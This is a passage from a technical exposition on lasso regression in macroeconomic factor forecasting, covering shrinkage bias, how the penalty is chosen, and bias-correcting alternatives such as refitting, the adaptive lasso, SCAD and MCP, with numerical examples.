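With uncorrelated regressors, C⁻¹ is the identity matrix and each coefficient shifts towards zero by lambda/2. If two regressors have a correlation of rho, each coefficient shifts towards zero by (lambda/2)/(1 + rho) when the coefficients have the same sign and by (lambda/2)/(1 − rho) when they have opposite signs. At rho = 0.8, these shifts are 0.56 times lambda/2 and five times lambda/2.

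When the *change* in a factor predicts the target, a forecaster should expect the coefficients on its current and lagged values to have opposite signs. Suppose the least-squares coefficients are 0.50 on this month's value and −0.50 on last month's, again with rho = 0.8, T = 400 and sigma = 1. Both t statistics are about 6 in absolute value. The lasso halves both coefficients at lambda = 0.10 and drops both regressors at lambda = 0.20. If the least-squares coefficients equal the true ones, dropping both regressors adds 0.10 to the expected squared forecast error, whereas estimating both by least squares adds about 0.005. A forecaster who suspects that changes matter could use the factor's current value and its change as the two regressors, so that a single coefficient measures the effect.

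With three regressors, the shift can also push a coefficient *away* from zero. Take past growth and two factors again, where past growth has a correlation of 0.6 with each factor and the factors are uncorrelated with each other. Let the least-squares coefficients be 0.10 on past growth and 0.50 on each factor. All three signs are positive, and C⁻¹·s works out at −0.71 for past growth and 1.43 for each factor. At lambda = 0.20 the estimates are:

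| Regressor | Least squares | Shift | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth | 0.10 | +0.07 | 0.17 |
| Factor 1 | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Factor 2 | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.36 |

The lasso raises the coefficient on past growth because each unit added to it can replace about 0.6 units of the coefficient on each factor, or 1.2 units in all, which lowers the total penalty. The sum of the three coefficients falls from 1.10 to 0.89, even though the coefficient on past growth rises. Anyone who read the coefficients as a description of the economy would conclude that past growth matters 70% more than it does in the least-squares fit.

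The forecast is less affected than the individual coefficients, taken separately, would imply, because their errors partly offset one another. If the least-squares coefficients are the true ones, the shift adds 0.021 to the expected squared forecast error, compared with 0.030 for three uncorrelated regressors at the same lambda. The shift formula gives the bias only when the lasso picks the same regressors with the same signs in nearly every sample. Otherwise, as in the uncorrelated case, the average has to include the samples in which a regressor drops out.

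### What the forecaster gets in return

The table of mean squared errors shows why the bias can be worth accepting. On an irrelevant factor, least squares has an error of 1 and the lasso has an error of about 0.012, which is almost 99% lower. On a strong factor, the lasso's error approaches 1 + c², which is 5 at a cutoff of 2. The lasso is more accurate than least squares when the true coefficient is below about 1.05 standard errors, and less accurate when it is above that.

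Fan and Li split the expected squared error of a forecast into noise that no method can predict and a *model error* that comes from using the wrong coefficients. If the factors are orthonormal in future months too, the model error is the sum of the squared coefficient errors, so each factor adds, on average, its entry in the table times sigma²/T.

In an example with T = 400, sigma = 1 and c = 2, two of 20 factors are strong, with true coefficients of 0.50, and the other 18 are useless. Least squares adds 20/400 = 0.050 to the expected squared error. The lasso adds about half as much, 0.025 for the two strong factors and 0.0005 for all 18 useless ones. If instead five of ten factors are strong, least squares adds 0.025 and the lasso adds 0.063. With this cutoff, the lasso adds less error than least squares only when useless factors outnumber strong ones by more than about four to one.

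Nearly all of the lasso's model error in these examples comes from the strong factors, and four fifths of that is squared bias. *On tight bounds for the Lasso* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for correlated, normally distributed predictors. It defines the bias using the estimate the lasso would give without noise, and finds that the squared bias in the fitted values dominates the variance.

A t test with the same cutoff does even better in the 20-factor example, adding 0.017. It keeps more noise from the useless factors but doesn't shrink the coefficients on the two strong ones. The lasso does better than the t test when the real effects are small, as in the row for m = 1. Effects seem to be small in many economic forecasts, but the forecaster seldom knows this in advance.

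The simulations by Fan and Li show the same dependence on signal strength. They drew 100 datasets of 40 observations with eight correlated predictors, three of which mattered, and measured each method's model error as a percentage of the least-squares error. With a noise standard deviation of 3, the median was 63% for the lasso, 68% for a best-subset search and 69% for their own flattening penalty. When they reduced the noise standard deviation to 1, the lasso's median stayed at 63%, while the subset search's fell to 54% and the flattening penalty's to 47%. The three real coefficients were easier to find and estimate with less noise, but the lasso still shrank them.

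Lowering the threshold when most effects are real limits the bias. Susmann and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises an estimate of the total mean squared error, using the formulas above. In their least noisy simulation with 4,000 observations, thresholding cut the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effects by about three quarters when no group had an effect, and slightly when every group had one.

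The choice between least squares and the lasso often makes only a modest difference to forecast accuracy. In the example with 20 factors, sigma² is 1, so the RMSFE is about 1.025 for least squares and 1.013 for the lasso, a difference of just over 1%. With 100 months instead of 400 and the same cutoff, the difference is about 4%. The bias matters more for estimating how strongly a factor affects the target than for forecast accuracy.

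### When the forecast is too timid

Smaller coefficients bring some forecasts closer to the average outcome and move others further from it. Suppose the true coefficients on two strong factors are 0.50 and −0.30, so that at lambda = 0.20 the lasso's average coefficients are 0.40 and −0.20. In a month when the first factor is at −2 and the second at 2, the true coefficients give a forecast of −1.6 and the lasso coefficients give −1.2, which is a quarter closer to the average outcome. But when the factors are at 1.2 and 2, the true coefficients give a forecast of zero because the two effects cancel. The lasso coefficients give 0.08 because the lasso shrinks the second effect by a larger proportion than the first.

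In a regression of outcomes on forecasts over many months, a slope above one means that outcomes tend to move by more than forecast, and a slope below one means that they tend to move by less. With orthonormal factors, the expected slope is the average of Σ beta_j·a_j divided by the average of Σ a_j², where a_j is the forecast's coefficient on factor j.

For the panel with two strong and 18 useless factors, the slope is 0.91 for least squares and 1.23 for the lasso. Least squares forecasts vary too much because of the noise in the 20 estimated coefficients. The lasso removes most of that noise, but its forecasts vary too little. Both problems are worse if the two real coefficients are 0.15 (three standard errors) instead of 0.50, where the slopes are 0.47 and 1.60. The lasso forecast is still more accurate in that case, with a model error of 0.023 against 0.050 for least squares, even though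 outcomes move 60% more than it predicts.

A lasso forecast can also move too much. If every factor in the panel is useless, the forecast should stay at the average outcome, but the lasso will sometimes select a useless factor. The forecast moves too little when most of its movement comes from factors whose true coefficients are well above their standard errors. A forecaster can check for this by regressing outcomes on past out-of-sample forecasts. A slope above one suggests that the forecasts moved too little, but it doesn't prove that the penalty is responsible, since measurement error in the factors can also distort the coefficients. If the penalty is responsible, Gao and Tsay suggest re-estimating the coefficients on the selected factors by least squares.

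## Choosing the penalty: good forecasts and the right factors pull apart

The examples so far took lambda as given. In practice the forecaster has to choose it, usually from the same data used to estimate the coefficients. *lassopack* (2019), which documents a set of lasso programs for the statistics package Stata, describes three ways to choose lambda: a penalty derived from theory, information criteria and cross-validation. It recommends basing the choice partly on the user's aim, since some users want good predictions and others want to know which variables belong in the model. With orthonormal factors, we can calculate how far those two aims conflict.

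### How forecasters set lambda

The theoretical approach sets the penalty just high enough to dominate the noise. If all r candidate factors are useless, their t statistics are r independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the largest in absolute value is usually below √(2·log r), where log is the natural logarithm. Using this bound as the cutoff c gives 2.1 for 10 candidates and 3.0 for 100. With T = 400 and sigma = 1, the corresponding lambdas are 0.21 and 0.30. The chance that the lasso still selects at least one useless factor is 28% with 10 candidates and 21% with 100.

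This choice limits the error relative to that of an ideal forecaster, who knows which true coefficients exceed their standard errors and keeps exactly those factors. In *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (2006), Zou recounts a proof by Donoho and Johnstone that with r factors, the error of soft thresholding is at most about 2·log r times the ideal forecaster's, and that no other method has a smaller guaranteed multiple when r is large. This bound is loose, since the multiple is 4.6 for 10 factors and 9.2 for 100.

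An information criterion adds a term to the in-sample error for each coefficient. For the lasso, the degrees-of-freedom result sets this term at 2·sigma²/T per non-zero coefficient. In the earlier example, with least-squares coefficients of 0.50, −0.30, 0.12, 0.08 and −0.03, the criterion is lowest at lambda = 0.06. The cutoff is then only 0.6, and the lasso keeps four factors. Raising lambda to 0.20 would also remove the fourth, but the extra shrinkage of the other three would increase the in-sample error by far more than the 2·sigma²/T removed with that factor. *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* (2024) points out that theory supports this criterion only when the errors are normal with constant variance.

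Cross-validation chooses lambda by measuring forecast errors directly. The forecaster splits the sample into K parts, often five or ten, and sets one part aside. For each lambda on a grid, the forecaster estimates the lasso on the other parts and records its squared errors on the part set aside. The forecaster repeats this for each part, picks the lambda with the smallest total squared error, and usually re-estimates the coefficients on the whole sample with that lambda. In *leave-one-out* cross-validation, each part is a single observation.

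### Overlapping outcomes

Cross-validation relies on held-out outcomes that were not used to fit the model, but neighbouring twelve-month growth rates share eleven months. If the forecaster holds out one rate but fits the model to its neighbours, a model that fits noise appears to forecast well, and the chosen lambda tends to be too small.

One remedy is to leave a gap around the held-out data. When Stock and Watson tuned their shrinkage methods in 2012 for forecasts h quarters ahead, they dropped the held-out quarter and the 2h + 2 quarters on each side of it. For forecasts four quarters ahead, that removes 21 quarters from a window of about 100. Another remedy is to hold out long unbroken stretches, so that only the months near their edges overlap with the remaining data. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), a study of euro area countries, tunes a relative of the lasso on five such blocks.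 It then forecasts the next period, adds that period to the sample and repeats the procedure.

A stricter version never uses the future to predict the past. *Autotune* (2025) describes splitting the sample into 2K blocks in time order and testing on each of the last K after estimating on all the blocks before it. The estimation samples are therefore shorter than the full sample. With 400 months and ten blocks, the five estimation samples range from 200 to 360 months and average 280. For a given cutoff, lambda is proportional to 1/√T, so a lambda that suits 280 months is about 20% too large for 400.

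Information criteria have a similar problem. Hansen's *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection* (2010) shows that for forecasts several steps ahead, the amount by which in-sample fit overstates a model's accuracy is no longer simply proportional to its number of coefficients. It depends on the *long-run variance*, which includes the correlations between errors in different months. The usual criteria are therefore biased, and so is leave-one-out cross-validation. Cheng and Hansen (2015) proved that leave-h-out cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the multi-step forecast error in large samples, even when the regressors are estimated factors. They averaged forecasts from several models rather than running a lasso, but the quantity to estimate is the same.

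The theoretical cutoff is affected most, because it assumes a standard error of sigma/√T. Suppose a twelve-month forecast error is the sum of twelve independent monthly shocks, and a useless factor has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a month earlier, 0.81 with its value two months earlier and so on. The true standard error of its coefficient is then about 2.9 times sigma/√T. A nominal cutoff of 2.1 standard errors is really only 0.75 standard errors, and the lasso keeps an average of 4.5 out of ten such factors instead of 0.3. *LASSO-Driven Inference in Time and Space* (2018) scales the penalty on each regressor by the long-run variance of the product of the regressor and the error, which gives persistent factors a higher threshold.

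Persistence also makes unrelated series look correlated in a finite sample. In simulations, *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods* (2022) found that the lasso selected variables more accurately after the serial dependence was filtered out. Principal components can be correlated by chance with the target, but not with one another.

### A chance of one in 2d

Even a forecaster with none of these difficulties, and with perfect knowledge of forecast accuracy, would seldom find exactly the right factors by tuning for accuracy. Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, proved this for d orthonormal regressors with independent normal errors, where only one regressor has a non-zero coefficient. In every sample they set lambda to the value that brings the lasso's fitted values closest to the true ones. No real forecaster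 could do this, since it requires knowing the true coefficients. Even so, the lasso selects the one relevant regressor and nothing else with probability

1/(2d).

That is 10% for d = 5 and 5% for d = 10. The formula doesn't include the sample size or the size of the true coefficient, so neither more data nor a stronger signal helps.

For the proof, let beta_1 be positive, let delta_j = b_j − beta_j be the error in each least-squares coefficient, and let s = lambda/2 be the threshold. As long as factor 1 stays in, its lasso coefficient is beta_1 + delta_1 − s, with an error of delta_1 − s. The useless factors all drop out only if s is at least M, the largest absolute value of their least-squares errors.

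Suppose first that delta_1 is positive and larger than M. Setting s = delta_1 removes every useless factor, and the shrinkage exactly cancels the error in b_1. The lasso then keeps only the right factor, with the right coefficient, so no other lambda can do better.

Now suppose that delta_1 is smaller than M, or negative. To exclude every useless factor, s must be at least M, which shrinks factor 1 too much. The least bad choice is s = M, with a squared error of (M − delta_1)². Lowering s by a small amount q lets one useless factor in with a coefficient of size q, so the squared error becomes

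(M − delta_1 − q)² + q².

The first term falls in proportion to q, while the second rises only with its square. For small enough q the total always falls, so the most accurate lambda lets in at least one useless factor. (If noise has made b_1 smaller than some useless coefficient in absolute value, no lambda selects the right set anyway.)

Success therefore requires delta_1 to be the largest of the d errors in absolute value, which has probability 1/d, and to be positive, which halves the probability to 1/(2d).

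Suppose a factor's true coefficient is 0.50 and its least-squares estimate is 0.53, while the least-squares estimates for two useless factors are 0.06 and 0.02. Excluding both useless factors requires lambda = 0.12, which cuts the first coefficient to 0.47 and gives a squared error of 0.0009. The most accurate lambda, 0.09, gives coefficients of 0.485, 0.015 and zero, and halves the squared error to 0.00045. The difference is small, so the forecast hardly depends on whether the useless factor is included, but the list of factors selected at lambda = 0.09 is wrong.

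With several relevant factors, Leng and colleagues prove that the probability of success stays below a constant that is less than one for every sample size. If the factors are strong, the argument above also shows that success occurs exactly when the *average* of their errors exceeds M, where an error is positive if least squares overstates the coefficient. Averages vary less than single errors, so success is less likely than with one strong factor. The probability is about 0.5% with two strong factors and 18 useless ones, compared with 2.5% with one strong factor and 19 useless ones.

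Leng and colleagues also allowed correlation in the case of one relevant and one useless regressor. The probability is 1/4 whatever the correlation.

### Why accuracy calls for a smaller penalty

The two goals conflict because lambda sets both the cutoff and the shrinkage. The table shows the effect of fixing the cutoff in advance for the panel with two strong and 18 useless factors, again with T = 400, sigma = 1 and true coefficients of 0.50. The last column shows how much the lasso's coefficient errors add to the expected squared forecast error.

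| Cutoff c | Useless factors kept, on average | Chance of exactly the right set | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 18 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1.14 | 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 43% | 0.026 |
| 2.45 | 0.3 | 77% | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.050 |

With the best fixed cutoff for forecasting, 1.14, the lasso almost never selects the right set of factors. With the theoretical cutoff for 20 candidates, 2.45, it selects the right set about three times in four, but the added error doubles. At a cutoff of 3, the selection is nearly perfect, but the forecast is no better than one from least squares on all 20 factors.

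Shrinkage causes this, since a t test with a cutoff of 3 selects the same factors and adds only 0.006. When the real effects are strong, a t test with a single cutoff can therefore both give good forecasts and select the right factors. When the effects are weak, these two aims conflict for a t test as well, because a high cutoff drops useful factors.

### As the sample grows

A method is *selection consistent* if its probability of choosing exactly the relevant factors tends to one as the sample size T grows. Whether the lasso is selection consistent depends on how fast lambda falls, and for a fixed number of factors the threshold rate is 1/√T.

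If lambda falls like 1/√T, the cutoff c stays constant. Knight and Fu (2000), in *Asymptotics for Lasso-Type Estimators*, derived the distribution that the lasso estimates approach in this case, without assuming normal errors. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√T, as it does for least squares, but the bias on relevant factors shrinks no faster than the sampling error. The probability that an irrelevant factor gets a coefficient of exactly zero stays below one, and Zou pointed out that the probability of selecting exactly the right set therefore does too. With m irrelevant orthonormal factors, the probability of selecting the right set tends to (2·Phi(c) − 1)^m.

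If lambda falls more slowly than 1/√T, the cutoff, measured in standard errors, rises without limit, and with orthonormal factors selection becomes consistent. But the estimation error then shrinks only as fast as lambda, as Zou shows, and in large samples it is almost entirely bias.

The next table compares both rules on the same 20-factor panel, starting from lambda = 0.20 at T = 400. Under the second rule, lambda falls in proportion to the fourth root of 1/T.

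| T | Standard error | Bias, lambda like 1/√T | Right set | Bias, lambda like T^(−1/4) | Right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 43% | −0.10 | 43% |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | −0.025 | 43% | −0.05 | 99.9% |
| 102,400 | 0.0031 | −0.0063 | 43% | −0.025 | nearly 100% |

Under the first rule the bias stays at two standard errors, while under the second it grows to four and then eight. A macroeconomic forecaster will never reach these limits, because 6,400 months is more than five centuries. The table is therefore useful mainly for showing the direction of each rule's effect.

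Consistent selection has another drawback. Pötscher and Leeb (2007), in *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, studied the orthogonal case and let the true coefficient shrink as the sample grows, which they consider a better guide to finite samples than holding it fixed. A method tuned for consistent selection misses any coefficient that stays a fixed fraction below the threshold, even when it is many standard errors from zero. In the last row of the table, the threshold under the second rule is eight standard errors. A factor whose true coefficient is four standard errors from zero would pass an ordinary t test in about 98% of samples, but the lasso would almost never keep it. Pötscher and Leeb prove the same for hard thresholding and for Fan and Li's flattening penalty, so removing the shrinkage does not solve the problem.

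Correlated regressors make selection harder still. Knight and Fu worked through a regression on a variable and its square, which have a correlation of 0.97. Only the variable affects the outcome. At a penalty equivalent to c = 2.5, the lasso drops the square in 62% of large samples, whereas it would drop a useless regressor that was uncorrelated with the variable in 99%.

Zou proved that for some patterns of correlation, no sequence of lambdas gives consistent selection. The earlier example of past growth and two factors shows how this can happen. Suppose the factors have true coefficients of 0.50 and past growth has a true coefficient of zero. Even without noise, the lasso gives past growth a coefficient of 0.07 at lambda = 0.20, because shifting weight onto it lowers the total penalty. Past growth again enters first, and it leaves only when lambda reaches zero. Orthonormal factors can't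 produce this failure, which is a good reason to leave lags of the target unpenalized.

### What cross-validation can deliver

Leng and colleagues object to using prediction accuracy alone to set lambda when the aim is to find the true variables. They say explicitly that their theorem is not a criticism of the lasso. Prediction is what matters in most applications, and the lasso can predict much better than least squares.

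Several proofs support cross-validation for prediction. Homrighausen and McDonald (2014), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso*, show that the expected prediction error with a cross-validated lambda approaches the error with the best possible lambda. The regressors need not be orthogonal, but the proof assumes independent errors and a fixed number of regressors that do not become collinear. With a fixed number of regressors, the error of plain least squares approaches the same limit, so the theorem can't show that cross-validation beats using no penalty.

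Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, bound the lasso's error in finite samples, allowing for more regressors than observations. They find that when K-fold cross-validation chooses the penalty, the error shrinks at the fastest possible rate, up to a small logarithmic factor.

These results don't show that cross-validation selects the right factors. Leng and colleagues assumed a lambda chosen with knowledge of the truth, which leaves open whether the noisier choice made by cross-validation might select better. Choudhury and Das (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the validity of Bootstrap*, answer this question for a fixed number of regressors and independent errors. They prove that the lambda from K-fold cross-validation falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so the cutoff stays bounded and selection is not consistent. If at least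 one regressor matters, the chosen cutoff does not converge to a single value as the sample grows. Homrighausen and McDonald report that, in their experience, cross-validation leads to models with too many variables.

These proofs of good prediction assume independent errors, which a twelve-month forecasting regression does not have. They still make cross-validation a reasonable default for a factor forecast, provided the forecaster leaves gaps between the training and validation periods. But the factors the lasso keeps at the cross-validated penalty are not good evidence of which ones drive the target.

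A forecaster who wants that evidence can add a second step. Tuning for prediction tends to let useless factors in but seldom drops relevant ones, so Leng and colleagues suggest tuning for prediction first and then setting to zero any surviving coefficient whose absolute value is below a second cutoff. Selection becomes consistent if this cutoff falls to zero more slowly than 1/√T. (Zou's remedy, the adaptive lasso, instead gives each factor its own penalty.) In the three-factor sample above, any second cutoff between 0.015 and 0.485 would leave only the relevant factor. When effects are weaker, this range is much narrower, and a cutoff that removes the useless factors will also remove some relevant ones.

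## Ways to correct the bias, and what each costs

The simplest correction, called *refitting* or the post-lasso, uses the lasso only to choose the factors and then runs least squares on those. Gao and Tsay recommend it for their factor forecasts. With orthonormal factors, each selected factor's coefficient returns to b_j. In the five-factor example at lambda = 0.20, the three selected coefficients move from 0.40, −0.20 and 0.02 back to 0.50, −0.30 and 0.12. The result is hard thresholding, the same as a t test with a cutoff of 2.

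With correlated regressors, refitting removes the whole shift caused by the penalty, including any shift away from zero. In the earlier example with past growth and two factors, the lasso coefficients of 0.17, 0.36 and 0.36 return to 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50. But refitting can't bring back a regressor that the lasso dropped. When the current and lagged values of a factor had coefficients of 0.50 and −0.50, the lasso dropped both at lambda = 0.20, so both coefficients stay at zero after refitting.

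### When refitting helps

The main theory comes from Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*. Suppose k of p candidate regressors matter. A forecaster who knew which ones could estimate the regression from T observations with a typical error proportional to √(k/T). The lasso's error is proportional to √(k·log p/T), where the extra factor of √(log p) comes from having to select the regressors using the data. Belloni and Chernozhukov prove that the error after refitting the selected regressors by least squares shrinks at least as fast as the lasso's, even when the lasso misses some relevant regressors. It shrinks faster if the lasso selects all the relevant ones and few others.

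Missing a regressor does little harm here because the lasso misses only those with small coefficients. With orthonormal factors, it drops factor j when |b_j| is at most lambda/2. If the noise in b_j is also below lambda/2, the true coefficient is at most lambda in size, so dropping the factor adds at most lambda² to the expected squared forecast error. The lasso already adds (lambda/2)² to that error for every strong factor it keeps, which is of the same order. The theorem assumes fixed regressors and independent normal errors, so it doesn't cover lags of the target or overlapping twelve-month outcomes.

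These rates also assume a penalty large enough to dominate the noise, and refitting can make forecasts worse when the penalty is smaller. In the earlier panel with two strong and 18 useless factors, refitting at the theoretical cutoff of 2.45 lowers the added squared forecast error from 0.035 to 0.010. At a cutoff of 1.14, which is best for the lasso's own forecasts, refitting raises it from 0.016 to 0.038, because the lasso selects four or five useless factors and refitting restores their coefficients to full size. A forecaster who plans to refit should therefore cross-validate the refitted forecast, since a lambda tuned for the plain lasso will usually be too small.

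Belloni and Chernozhukov also propose dropping more regressors after the lasso. Refitting always improves the in-sample fit, and their rule removes the regressors with the smallest lasso coefficients as long as at least half of that improvement remains. In the five-factor example, refitting lowers the average squared error by 3 × 0.10² = 0.03. Removing factor 3 raises it by 0.12² = 0.0144, slightly less than half of that improvement, so the rule removes factor 3 and keeps factors 1 and 2.

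### Factors that survive by luck

Refitted estimates are still biased, because a weak factor is selected mostly when noise has inflated its coefficient. At a cutoff of 2 standard errors, a selected factor with a true coefficient of 1 standard error has an average refitted coefficient of 2.48 standard errors. The average is 2.80 when the true coefficient is 2, 3.29 when it is 3, and 4.06 when it is 4, so the bias shrinks as the factor gets stronger.

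In the samples where the lasso keeps the factor with a true coefficient of one standard error, refitting gives a mean squared error of 2.6 squared standard errors. The lasso estimate has a mean squared error of only 0.44 because the lasso shrinks the coefficient.

The usual confidence intervals from the refitted regression are wrong for the same reason. An ordinary 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it contains zero only if |t_j| is at most 1.96. A factor that survives a cutoff of 2 always has a larger t statistic, so if the factor is useless, the interval never contains the true coefficient, which is zero. If the true coefficient is one standard error, the interval contains it in 84% of the samples in which the factor survives.

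Gao and Tsay refer to refitting as post-selection inference, but that term normally means tests and intervals that account for the selection. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, construct such intervals for normal errors. They show that the lasso picks a given set of variables with given signs exactly when the sample satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Among the samples that do, a refitted coefficient follows a normal distribution with part of its range cut off. The 95% interval consists of the true values that would put the observed estimate in the middle 95% of that truncated distribution.

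With orthonormal factors, the only restriction on factor j is |t_j| > c, so the intervals are easy to compute. For factor 1, with a t statistic of 10, the ordinary and corrected intervals are both 0.40 to 0.60. For factor 3, with a t statistic of 2.4, the ordinary interval is 0.02 to 0.22 and the corrected one is −0.03 to 0.21, so the factor is no longer significant. Lee and colleagues also give a version that conditions on the signs of the coefficients, which takes less computing when the lasso selects many variables. It gives factor 3 an interval of −0.35 to 0.21. They warn that intervals can become very wide when a variable has barely entered the model.

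The same pattern appears in the diabetes data. The lasso kept four of the ten predictors, and the corrected intervals for the strong predictors were almost identical to the ordinary ones. One blood measurement was significant by the ordinary interval but not by the corrected one. Choosing the variables on half the data and estimating on the other half led to the same conclusion, but the intervals were about √2 times as wide. None of these intervals changes the forecast.

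### Corrections that shrink less

Several methods keep some shrinkage for borderline factors and reduce or remove it for strong ones. Here s denotes the selection threshold, which is lambda/2 for the lasso.

The *relaxed lasso*, which Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2007, mixes the lasso with the refit. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) gives a simplified version:

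theta·(lasso coefficient) + (1 − theta)·(refitted coefficient).

In the relaxed lasso, theta = 1 gives the lasso and theta = 0 gives the refit. With orthonormal factors, each surviving coefficient shrinks by theta·s, so lambda sets the cutoff and theta sets the shrinkage. Meinshausen's aim was partly to stop cross-validation from selecting so many useless variables, which happens when one number sets both. But the forecaster now has to tune two numbers. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) also argues that the relaxed lasso inherits the lasso's mistakes in selection. That matters for correlated lags, but with orthonormal factors the lasso ranks the factors in the same order as a best-subset search.

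Zou's *adaptive lasso* gives each factor its own penalty, which is smaller when the factor's initial estimate is larger. If the penalty on factor j is lambda·|a_j|/|b_j|, the formula in Hagiwara becomes

sign(b_j)·(|b_j| − lambda/(2|b_j|))₊.

The threshold s is now √(lambda/2), and a surviving coefficient shrinks by s²/|b_j|, so larger coefficients shrink less. Setting lambda to 0.02 keeps the threshold at 0.10. Keeping lambda at 0.20 would raise the threshold to 0.32 and leave only factor 1.

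Weighting the penalties also helps with correlated regressors. In the earlier example, the lasso kept past growth even without noise, although its true coefficient was zero. The adaptive lasso gives past growth a very large penalty because its initial estimate is close to zero. Medeiros and Mendes, in *Estimating High-Dimensional Time Series Models*, extend the theory to economic time series. They prove that selection is consistent when the errors are non-normal and possibly correlated, with variance that changes over time, and they suggest factor selection as one application.

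Simulations in *Distributional Results for Thresholding Estimators in High-Dimensional Gaussian Regression Models* (2011) suggest that the orthonormal formula also describes the adaptive lasso well when regressors are moderately correlated (at 0.3 and 0.5), but not when they are highly collinear, as successive values of a slow-moving factor often are.

Fan and Li's flattening penalty is known as SCAD, short for "smoothly clipped absolute deviation". Breheny and Huang (2011), in *Coordinate descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized regression*, give its exact solution for one coefficient. For |b_j| between s and 2s, SCAD shrinks the coefficient by s, just as the lasso does. Between 2s and gamma·s, the estimate has absolute value

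((gamma − 1)·|b_j| − gamma·s)/(gamma − 2),

and beyond gamma·s it is b_j, with no shrinkage. Fan and Li used gamma = 3.7.

The *minimax concave penalty*, or MCP, comes from Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*. It starts to reduce the shrinkage immediately above the threshold. For |b_j| between s and gamma·s, the estimate has absolute value

(|b_j| − s)/(1 − 1/gamma),

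and it equals b_j beyond that. As gamma grows the estimate approaches the lasso, and as gamma falls to 1 it approaches hard thresholding.

The table shows the results of every method on the same five factors with a threshold of 0.10. The relaxed lasso uses theta = 0.5, and SCAD and MCP both use gamma = 3.7, so they stop shrinking at 0.37. All the methods drop factors 4 and 5.

| Method | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
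|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Refit | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| Relaxed lasso | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.48 | −0.27 | 0.04 |
| SCAD | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.02 |
| MCP | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.03 |

The SCAD and MCP penalties are not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. The objective as a whole is still convex if the squared error curves upward by more than the penalty curves downward. According to Breheny and Huang, this holds if gamma is above 1/v for MCP or above 1 + 1/v for SCAD, where v is the smallest eigenvalue of the regressors' correlation matrix. With orthonormal factors, v is 1 and every permitted gamma qualifies, so the danger disappears. With two regressors that have a correlation of 0.8, v is 0.2, so MCP needs a gamma above 5 and SCAD one above 6. At a cutoff of 2, shrinkage would then continue up to t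 statistics of at least 10 for MCP and 12 for SCAD, which undoes much of the reduction in bias. Zhang designed MCP to depart from convexity as little as possible for a given threshold and a given point where the shrinkage ends.

### The price in squared error

The next table gives each method's mean squared error, in squared standard errors, at a cutoff of 2 and with the same settings. Least squares without selection would have an error of 1 in every row.

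| True coefficient, in standard errors | Lasso | Refit | Relaxed lasso | Adaptive lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.63 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 2.03 | 2.38 | 3.27 | 4.44 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 4.93 | 1.23 | 2.10 | 2.72 | 4.75 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

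Refitting cuts the error on a very strong factor from 5 to 1 but raises the error on an irrelevant factor from 0.012 to 0.26. SCAD looks nearly ideal in the top and bottom rows. In the rows between, it is hardly better than the lasso, because it shrinks the coefficient of any factor with a t statistic below 7.4.

The best correction therefore depends on how strong the real factors are. In the panel with two strong factors, whose true coefficients are 0.50 (ten standard errors), and 18 useless ones, the lasso adds 0.026 to the squared forecast error. The refit adds 0.017, the relaxed lasso 0.014, the adaptive lasso 0.008, and SCAD and MCP 0.006 each. A forecaster who knew the two real factors would add 0.005. If the true coefficients are 0.15 (three standard errors), the relaxed lasso does best, adding 0.016. The refit adds 0.022, and SCAD adds 0.023, the same as the lasso.

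Refitting can also turn a forecast that moves too little into one that moves too much. With the coefficients of 0.15, regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 1.60 for the lasso and 0.69 after refitting, so outcomes move only about 70% as much as the refitted forecasts. Halfway between the lasso and the full refit, at theta = 0.5, the slope is almost exactly 1. That is partly a coincidence of these numbers, but it is a good reason to try values of theta between 0 and 1 before settling on a full refit.

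### The debiased lasso

The *debiased lasso* sounds like one more way to improve the forecast, but it has a different purpose. It adds to each lasso coefficient an estimate of what the penalty removed, calculated from the lasso's residuals e(t+h). With orthonormal factors, the corrected coefficient is

(lasso coefficient) + (1/T)·Σ g(j,t)·e(t+h).

The average product of factor j and the residual is b_j minus the lasso coefficient, so adding it to the lasso coefficient gives b_j. This holds for every factor, including those the lasso dropped. The five coefficients return to 0.50, −0.30, 0.12, 0.08 and −0.03, and the forecast becomes the same as that of least squares on all the factors. In the 20-factor panel, its added error is 0.050, about twice the lasso's.

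With correlated regressors, the correction also uses an approximate inverse of their covariance matrix, so the method works even when there are more regressors than observations. It is meant to give confidence intervals for individual coefficients. Lee and colleagues explain that these intervals are for the coefficients of the full true model, whereas their own intervals are for the coefficients of the model the lasso selected. For a dozen orthonormal factors, ordinary least squares already gives the full-model intervals.

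### Coefficients near the cutoff

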